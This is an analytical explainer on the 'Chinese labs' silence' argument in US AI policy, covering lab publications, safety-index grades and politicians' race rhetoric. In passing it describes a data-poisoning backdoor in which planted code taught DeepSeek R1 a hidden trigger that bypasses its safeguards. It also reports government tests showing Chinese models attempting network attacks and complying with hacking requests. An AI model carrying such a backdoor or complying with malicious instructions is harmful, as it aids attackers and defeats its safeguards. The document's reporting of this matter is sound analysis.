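# What Chinese AI Labs' Silence on Safety Shows, and How American Arguments for Racing Use It

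## What is the argument from Chinese labs' silence?

The argument from Chinese labs' silence is a line of reasoning in American debate about AI policy. It starts from the observation that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers of large AI models publish much less than the leading American developers about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm from AI, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Its conclusion is that the United States must not slow or regulate its own AI industry, because China will not hold back. The reasoning depends on what historians call an argument from silence, in which someone concludes that a thing did not happen, or that people did not believe it, because no one reported it.

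Silence here means not publishing how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A company can be silent in this sense and still publish long documents on content rules, privacy and ordinary security. The Chinese companies are not secretive in general. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.*, told a House committee that many Chinese firms give their models away together with detailed technical reports. But companies that explain at length how they built a model often leave out what harm it could do.

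### The developers and their distance from the frontier

Claims about "Chinese labs" generalise over a very mixed group of companies. The best known abroad is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. In January 2025, its R1 model set off a fall in the chip maker Nvidia's shares that was the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models, and MiniMax is another start-up of the same generation. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, build models alongside much larger businesses. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models,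 including a food-delivery firm, against three American companies competing at the frontier.

Many of these companies release open-weight models. Weights are the parameters inside a model that determine its output, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone may download, use and modify them. Most of the top American models are closed, and customers reach them only through the developer's service. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, add filters or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

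The gap between Chinese companies and the American frontier depends on the measure and the month. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In the spring of 2026, the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). Chan linked the lag to scarce computing power, which he traced to US export controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

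In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. On Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, K3 placed above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. The title of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the mood but overstated K3's progress. A week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest American models at offensive cyber tasks. Still, the lag in that field had shrunk. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quoted a separate analysis by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that recent models from Z.ai and DeepSeek matched closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

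By autumn, reports conflicted on whether Chinese labs were catching up. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, though this percentage can't be converted into months. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported problems at two leading start-ups. Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad, which a new US rule restricts. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) said the lag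 could be as long as nine months. A fair estimate of the lag at the end of 2026 is four to nine months, and it may be growing.

The number matters because closeness is what makes slowing down look expensive. A country ten years ahead could pause at leisure.

### What a lab can publish about catastrophic risk

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and ties it to measures such as tighter security around the weights or a delay in release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. A framework is a promise about future conduct, so a company can write it long before any of its models comes near the threshold.

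A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause catastrophic harm. One example is the British and American test of Kimi K3. The evaluators gave the model initial access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The evaluators also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned about 20 of these flaws into a full takeover, but K3 did not manage this with any of them. The evaluators also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

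That last result is direct evidence about Moonshot's practice, so it requires no inference from silence. It does not show that American safeguards would have done better, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The result also came from two governments rather than from Moonshot. When a developer publishes a test like this itself, outsiders learn both the result and that the developer checked.

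Developers usually report their own tests in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. A card can cover accuracy and bias at length but leave out weapons, so publishing one doesn't necessarily end a lab's silence on safety. When a company's leaders give an interview, write an essay or sign an open letter, they commit the company to very little, but they reach people who will never read a system card.

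### Three silences

People who speak of the Chinese labs' silence on safety may mean that the labs' leaders do not talk publicly about superintelligence, that the labs publish no policy, or that they publish no test results.

Silence about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is the weakest evidence of the three. It is also only partial, since Chan noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. Custom may explain some of the silence, because someone can evidently work on AI risks for years without adopting the American way of talking about them. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and met a professor who had published extensively on AI safety. He asked whether the professor's colleagues compare their estimates of the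 probability of AI catastrophe over lunch, and whether they read *AI 2027*, a much-discussed American scenario. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to Labenz's episode on the trip, the answer to both was no, and the scenario was "too political".

The lack of a published policy is more serious, because some of the companies had promised one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers from several countries agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The Chinese signatories have not done so, and Labenz, who is otherwise sympathetic to Chinese safety work, considers this a real failure. A broken promise is more informative than silence from a company that never made one. But it directly shows only that the company has not publicly committed to a policy, and doesn't show what the company does when a model is ready for release.

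Missing test results are the kind of silence closest to what labs actually do, but by Labenz's count, five of ten companies publish safety evaluations. That count may overstate their safety work, since a "safety evaluation" can be a check on whether a chatbot produces insults, which has no bearing on weapons or loss of control. Still, it is false that Chinese labs publish nothing on safety.

A company can have one of these gaps without the others. Its founder may warn about superintelligence in every interview while the company has no written safety policy, or it may publish thorough test results even though its founder never gives interviews. Americans who cite the silence should therefore specify which publication is missing and from which company.

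### The five steps

The best-known statement of the argument is "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" It comes from an opponent, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing that works on AI safety. His opinion piece for *Time*, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, calls the reasoning "flawed logic". As a critic, Tse has some reason to make the view sound crude. Labenz, another critic, gives a fuller version under the name of the "but China" endpoint. It holds that China doesn't care about safety, that China will never slow down, and that anything the United States does is a gift to Beijing.

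Neither version mentions what the labs publish. With the silence put in as the evidence, and the missing links supplied, the argument runs like this:

1. Chinese labs publish little about catastrophic risk.
2. So they do little about it.
3. So China does not take the risk seriously.
4. So China will not slow down.
5. So the United States must not slow down or regulate.

Step 1 is the only step an observer can check by reading. Step 2 infers private conduct from public documents, and it fails if a lab tests its models for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results. Step 3 could fail even if step 2 were true of every lab in the country, because a government can worry about a risk that its companies neglect. Step 4 is a forecast, and it could be wrong because a government indifferent to catastrophe might still slow AI down to protect jobs or political control, or a chip shortage might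 slow it whatever the government wants. A government may also take the risk very seriously and race anyway, because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. Step 5 turns the forecast into a recommendation, which requires a premise about American interests that the first four steps don't supply. Some rules might reduce the United States' lead only slightly, or might be worth having because American models could harm Americans.

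The argument also shifts from companies in steps 1 and 2 to the state in steps 3 and 4, where "China" has to mean the state because no start-up can decide whether a country slows down. Their goals can differ. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services rather than to reach AGI, while DeepSeek and Alibaba describe AGI as a goal. If the companies' stated ambitions are a poor guide to the state's, their silence on safety may also be a poor guide to the state's position.

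Each added inference makes the whole chain less likely to hold. Suppose someone accepts step 1 and gives each of the four inferences after it an 80 percent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold. The chance that the whole chain holds is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The conclusion is at least that likely, and could be more likely, because steps 4 and 5 can have other support. For example, a person may think that Beijing will press ahead for economic or military reasons without ever considering what DeepSeek publishes. The general claim that the United States must not slow or regulate AI because China would overtake it, usually called the race argument, therefore does not depend on the labs' silence.

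The silence can also support step 5 without step 4. In the reasoning that Tse attributes to his opponents, regulation would risk falling behind, and since China supposedly does not put safety first, racing ahead is safer in the long run. This combines two arguments. One is that American restraint is futile because China will not match it, which depends on step 4. The other is that a Chinese lead would be especially dangerous because careless developers would hold it, which goes directly from steps 2 and 3 to step 5. Good evidence that Chinese labs take care in private would undercut the claim that they are careless, but it would do much less to weaken the claim that China will not slow down, since careful developers can race too.

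## Who in American policy debate has used it, and on what evidence?

American politicians often say that the United States cannot slow down because China will not, but they hardly ever mention what Chinese labs publish. Of twenty of the better-known American statements on China and AI policy between January 2025 and November 2026, only one cites the labs' failure to publish, and it comes from a researcher who wants stronger safety rules in China and does not argue for racing. Six rest on the assumption that China would press on during an American slowdown or would handle AI less safely. The other thirteen rest on other grounds, such as rivalry, the theft of American technology or the nature of the Chinese Communist Party. A different selection would shift these numbers, but explicit appeals to the silence are rare, and most of the people who have stated the full argument are critics of it.

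### The reaction to DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, on the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", used the model to defend the revocation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he said R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could build a strong model, but it did not show whether China would restrain its companies. Sacks treated that question as settled. China already had binding rules on what chatbots may say, so the claim that it would not restrain its companies would have been at best half right.

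Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after attending Trump's inauguration. In it he told Trump that America "Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. His letter warned that China's capabilities were growing and that America risked falling behind.

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company, manipulates its answers to fit Party propaganda, and very probably distilled American models. The committee also put the American lead at about three months, rather than the often-cited eighteen. CyberScoop reported that it wanted the government to strengthen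 export controls and prepare in case they fail. The committee could have made the same complaints about espionage, censorship and copying even if DeepSeek had an exemplary safety framework.

Earlier that year, the White House had invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, increase government use of AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. It contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with "autocratic, authoritarian AI" from the Communist Party, an argument about who would hold the technology. The plan, published in July 2025, opened by declaring a race for global dominance and called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state laws on AI.

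Lobbying groups were more willing to predict what China would do. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Both groups assume that Chinese developers would not slow down if American ones did.

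### Hearings and speeches in the first half of 2026

In Congress, the usual theme was domination. At a Breitbart event on 26 March, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana warned that if the Chinese win the race, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Senator Jim Banks's office, *Exclusive*, 2026). In June, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero of the contest and China as the supervillain (Senator Jim Banks's office, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Neither argument depends on how Chinese labs test their models, and an adversary with excellent safety testing would presumably be a greater threat.

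The House China committee held a hearing on 16 April titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the argument from theft in the most detail. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that Chinese companies had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. He also cited the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Mahmood argued that distillation would explain why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind American ones, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. He wanted Congress to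 ensure that government AI offices were well staffed and to help companies resist distillation.

One passage in Mahmood's testimony comes close to discussing safety. He described how a Western researcher planted manipulated text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and the researcher could then use a hidden trigger to bypass R1's safeguards. Mahmood used this to warn that Chinese intelligence might do the same to American models, though he could also have used it to argue that DeepSeek was careless.

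The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, relied more on evidence about the models themselves. In June, CNAS (2026) identified at least seven Chinese developers whose systems pose serious national security challenges, and stressed the Party's plans to modernise its military with advanced AI. The Washington Times (2026) highlighted the think tank's claim that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. In August, CNAS (2026) called Chinese safeguards "consistently weak". In tests by the US government's CAISI, one DeepSeek model had complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models had refused nearly all of them.

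Like the test of Kimi K3, these results are direct evidence of how a released model behaves, but they don't show whether DeepSeek ran the same tests, saw the same results and released the model anyway. CNAS also asked the US government to publish its own risk assessments of advanced Chinese systems, which would supply some of the information the developers leave out.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

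By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts at pacing, which means deliberately slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. At a public event on 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In that quotation, Bessent states step 4 of the argument as a fact and goes straight to step 5.

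The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that favours talks on pacing, read Bessent's remark as presuming that China would not cooperate on governing AI. On an optimistic reading, a Chinese offer could therefore change his mind, but the think tank also allowed for a pessimistic reading, in which no offer would.

Bessent's other statements suggest the basis for his forecast. In May, during the summit in Beijing, he told CNBC that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June, he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By November, he was preparing a dialogue with Beijing on "superintelligence". *US and China should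 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

These positions can be compatible. A government might share testing methods and still refuse to pause, and Bessent may believe that Beijing talks only because it is behind. But if he thought China was indifferent to the dangers of AI, he would have little reason to trade testing methods with it. His forecast seems to be based on a view of how rivals behave when one of them leads.

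Bessent came closest to a claim about Chinese carelessness in a post on X in the spring of 2026, where he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". This presupposes that another country's standard would be less safe. He could have noted that Chinese labs publish no safety policies, but the sentence Transformer quotes offers no evidence.

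On 13 September, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down, a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump whether it should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day, he told a Los Angeles conference by phone that the warnings about AI were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

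Trump's argument does not rely on the labs' silence. He thinks the danger is imaginary, so he cannot consistently blame China for neglecting it. His case depends on how much the winner would gain, and it would be the same if DeepSeek published more about safety than Anthropic does.

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against an AI moratorium on 13 September, telling CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (ChinaTechNews, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he wanted the companies' leaders to meet members of Congress and work out a balance, but that Congress would not take the lead. On 15 September, he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. Reuters'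 *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the companies can regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should."

That last remark is hard to reconcile with the one about China. If American companies all slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much ground as it would under a moratorium of the same length. David Sacks, by then out of office, took the same position on 13 September. In the posts that Garekar quotes, he supported any company's decision to withhold a frightening model, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer rivals, and did not mention China. Both men seem to object more to compulsion than to slowing down, and the threat from China is no reason to prefer a voluntary slowdown to a compulsory one.

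Johnson also rejected any transnational agency, but said he was sure that Trump and Xi Jinping would need to "make commitments to one another" on AI. So he saw some value in Chinese promises. Beijing publicly replied by accusing the Americans of fearmongering, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

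Congress returned to the subject on 20 November, after the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee had spent seven months examining why American companies adopt Chinese models. Their investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks.

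Most of the chairmen's findings are about dependence, price, distillation and state support. But they also raised a catastrophic risk, and here too the evidence was a test by outsiders. An American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

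### What the statements rest on

| What the speaker relies on | Number | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| The labs' failure to publish | 1 | A researcher on Chinese AI regulation (late 2025) |
| An unsupported assumption that China would race on or be less safe | 6 | David Sacks on R1 (January 2025); American Edge Project (2025); Leading the Future (August 2025); Bessent on global standards (spring 2026); Bessent on a pause (September 2026); Johnson (September 2026) |
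| Rivalry, theft, the Communist Party, dependence or tests of models | 13 | Wang (January 2025); OpenAI (2025); House China committee (April 2025); AI Action Plan (July 2025); Banks (March 2026); Mahmood (April 2026); CNAS (June and August 2026); Bessent on the "biggest risk" (June 2026); Mast (June 2026); Amodei on chip controls (September 2026); Trump (September 2026); House chairmen (November 2026) |

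The border between the last two rows is a matter of judgement. Trump could move up a row, because he answered a question about slowing down by saying he wanted to keep the lead, which makes sense only if China would keep going. Critics sometimes read too much into the statements in the middle row. "The Chinese won't pause" doesn't mean "the Chinese don't care about safety", and a listener can't tell whether the labs' publishing habits influenced the belief. Perhaps they did so indirectly, since officials who hear from advisers that Chinese companies have no safety policies might absorb the conclusion and forget the reason. Nothing in the public remarks confirms this.

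The only explicit appeal to the labs' silence comes from a co-author of a 2025 paper on Chinese AI regulation, writing informally about the paper's ideas. The researcher wants Chinese companies to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to follow published safety policies, and argues that Beijing already has the legal power to require this. One reason is diplomatic. The researcher doesn't expect American leaders to take Chinese leaders' speeches about safety seriously while every frontier AI company in China has worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI, Elon Musk's company. A binding Chinese law at least as strong as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, might help bring the United States back to negotiations.

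In this version, the silence damages Beijing's credibility and makes an agreement harder to reach. The remedy is for China to publish more. The researcher worries nearly as much about catastrophe from Chinese AI as from American AI, but does not argue for racing. The claim about American leaders is a prediction, though, and the events of 2026 support it only weakly. Bessent and Johnson doubted that China would hold back, but neither mentioned the missing policies. The Trump administration also entered talks without waiting for a Chinese law, and it agreed to an alert channel and planned to exchange testing practices.

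### One premise, several policies

Campaigns with very different aims have relied on the belief that China will not hold back. Bessent and Johnson used it against a pause. A year or two earlier, opponents of California's SB 1047 had used it against a much smaller measure, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The warning needs far more support when used against a testing rule, which might delay a release by a few weeks, than against a moratorium, which stops work for as long as it lasts. News coverage can blur this difference. On CNN, Johnson was discussing a moratorium, but *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) summarizes him as predicting that China will overtake the United States if the government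 begins to regulate.

Others conclude that Washington should slow China down. In a report on chips, the House Select Committee on the CCP argued that China still can't make advanced AI chips at the scale and quality it needs, and that the United States has not fully exploited this weakness. Amodei called for both pacing and chip controls. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that he urged tighter export limits and a crackdown on distillation, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down. Nvidia, which sells the chips, maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks agreed that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Both sides want to beat China, so that aim can't settle their dispute.

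The argument for chip controls is also in tension with the case against a pause. Supporters of the controls believe that outsiders can slow China whether or not it wants to slow down. If they are right, China's own choice matters less than Bessent's remark implies.

Others want action against the Chinese models themselves. Semafor reported that Washington has threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies and that Beijing has vowed to retaliate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, answered that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. Her reply is fair for an American company worried about its data going to China, but it doesn't address the risk of a criminal using a private machine to run a DeepSeek model that complies with harmful requests.

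So far the administration has imposed more on American developers than on Chinese ones. In June 2026, it used export-control law to keep two Anthropic models off the market for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could bypass the cybersecurity safeguards. The Center for American Progress describes a secret review system for frontier models that works like licensing but exempts Chinese open-weight models, partly because American technology companies had resisted restrictions on them. So although the administration says it can't pause, it has already accepted some delay to American releases when it thought the danger was real.

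A person can fear a Chinese victory and still support regulation. On the same day as Johnson's interview, Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, called for guardrails to protect children, workers and national security, "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

### How companies spread the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth co-author have traced how American technology companies used the idea of a race with China to win policies they wanted. The fourth co-author set out much of the research in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The four date American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan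 Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in fields such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors move ahead.

The race story was circulating in Washington years before DeepSeek existed, and before any American lab had published a frontier safety framework to compare with a Chinese one. So the story can't have come from the Chinese labs' silence. At most, that silence has given people who already believed in the race another reason to believe in it.

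Much of the paper's evidence links the message to money. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and several of his AI appointees had worked for or invested in companies with a stake in the outcome. Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that people can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it.

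This evidence shows that the story was useful to the companies telling it, but not that they disbelieved it. Nor does it show that officials would have chosen differently without the lobbying, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI. Commercial interests also conflicted, as in the fight between Nvidia and the supporters of chip controls. Transformer has a stake too, which the article discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), financed two of the research centres that shaped Biden's export controls and has close links with Anthropic.

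The authors grant that some who tell the story are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Considerable evidence supports those concerns. A jury convicted Ding, a DeepSeek model helped with every hacking request CAISI's testers made, and in 2024 hackers backed by the Chinese state broke into major American broadband providers to spy on politicians, as Mahmood reminded the House committee. An official who knows about these cases can reasonably fear a Chinese lead in AI without knowing which safety documents DeepSeek publishes.

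## How silent are the Chinese labs?

Step 1 of the argument, that Chinese labs publish little about catastrophic risk, is mostly true. As of June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no frontier safety framework, and outside reviewers found almost nothing to grade in what the three had disclosed about dangerous capabilities. The claim became less accurate during 2026, because between August and October Z.ai, Moonshot and ByteDance each spoke publicly about cyberattacks or weapons as risks from AI models like their own. It is also almost as true of some American and European companies as of the Chinese ones.

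### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The broadest audit comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, graded eight companies on evidence up to 8 November. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) followed in July, with evidence up to 3 June, and added the French company Mistral.

For each edition, the institute's staff collected public documents such as system cards, research papers and policies, and sent the companies a survey. A panel of outside experts, eight in December and seven in the summer, then gave letter grades in six domains. The experts chose how to weight the indicators within each domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades into an overall score on the American college scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The last four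 columns of the table give domain grades from the summer edition.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | C |
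| Meta (US) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (China) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | C- |
| xAI (US) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral (France) | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

The three Chinese companies averaged 0.74 in the summer, compared with 2.32 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral came last. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". The clearest gap in the grades is between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American-owned, and the other companies, with Meta in between.

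The overall grade is a poor measure of silence about catastrophe, because much of it concerns other things. The summer edition's 37 indicators include watermarks, user privacy, military contracts and whistleblower policies. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey, and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The three domains closest to catastrophic risk make up half of the overall score. Two of them, risk assessment and safety frameworks, are in the table. The third is existential safety, meaning a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. All three Chinese companies got an F in that domain, but so did Meta and xAI, and the best grade was a D+.

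The risk assessment grades are the most relevant to missing test results. They cover how a company has tested its current flagship model, including tests of dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and controlled trials of how much the model helps people cause harm. All three Chinese companies got an F. No company in the index, American or Chinese, had run such a controlled trial on the model under review.

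An F here means that a company disclosed too little for the panel to give it credit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. DeepSeek's F reflects its silence, so it isn't separate evidence that the company does not test its models.

The current harms domain depends less on what companies choose to publish, because it draws on reported incidents and on benchmarks from universities and non-profits. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. DeepSeek got a D-. Z.ai's and Alibaba's models therefore behave better than the companies' safety disclosures would suggest. But these benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, stays honest and treats people fairly, so a good result doesn't rule out that the model could help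 someone build a weapon.

All three Chinese companies scored lower in the summer than in December. In risk assessment, Z.ai fell from a D+ to an F, and DeepSeek and Alibaba fell from a D to an F. Two panel members had left and one had joined, but Anthropic's overall score moved by only 0.01, so the experts probably had not become much stricter generally. The risk assessment grades may also have fallen because that domain covers only current flagship models. A company that published tests of one model, then released a stronger model without publishing any, would lose credit for the earlier tests even if they were still public.

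Z.ai is the least silent of the three. It answered the institute's survey both times, while DeepSeek and Alibaba answered neither. The December edition credited it with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, and reported that it was developing a plan for existential risk. That winter, the institute urged Z.ai to publicise its full safety framework, but urged DeepSeek and Alibaba to establish one first. This suggests that the institute believed Z.ai already had some kind of internal policy. By the summer, it was advising all three to publish a full framework.

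In the summer edition, the institute judged that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulations rather than their own initiative. If so, the companies earned even their low grades largely by doing what Beijing requires.

### What else DeepSeek leaves out

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose December 2025 edition included DeepSeek, measures how much companies reveal about their models in general. Graders award one point per indicator, and only if the company's disclosures answer a specific question. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives DeepSeek four out of fifteen points on a set of indicators about training data.

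DeepSeek got credit for explaining how and why it used other models to generate training data for R1, and for describing how and why it filters data. It got no credit on its main sources of public, licensed or human-written data. It had not named its web crawler, and when someone asked on the code-sharing site GitHub for the name, nobody answered.

This helps in interpreting DeepSeek's silence about catastrophic risk, although none of it concerns that risk. The company explains its training methods at length but discloses little about its training data. Its silence on safety could come partly from a general habit of publishing research and withholding most other things.

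### The promises at Seoul and at home

Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, joined later. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had published one, and Z.ai still hadn't in June 2026. Mistral also signed and had not published a framework either. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they are not breaking them by staying silent.

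Several leading Chinese institutions launched a joint body, the China AI Safety & Development Association, at the Paris summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Although a national association can represent a country at summits, it can't fulfil a company's promise to say which results would make that company hold back a model.

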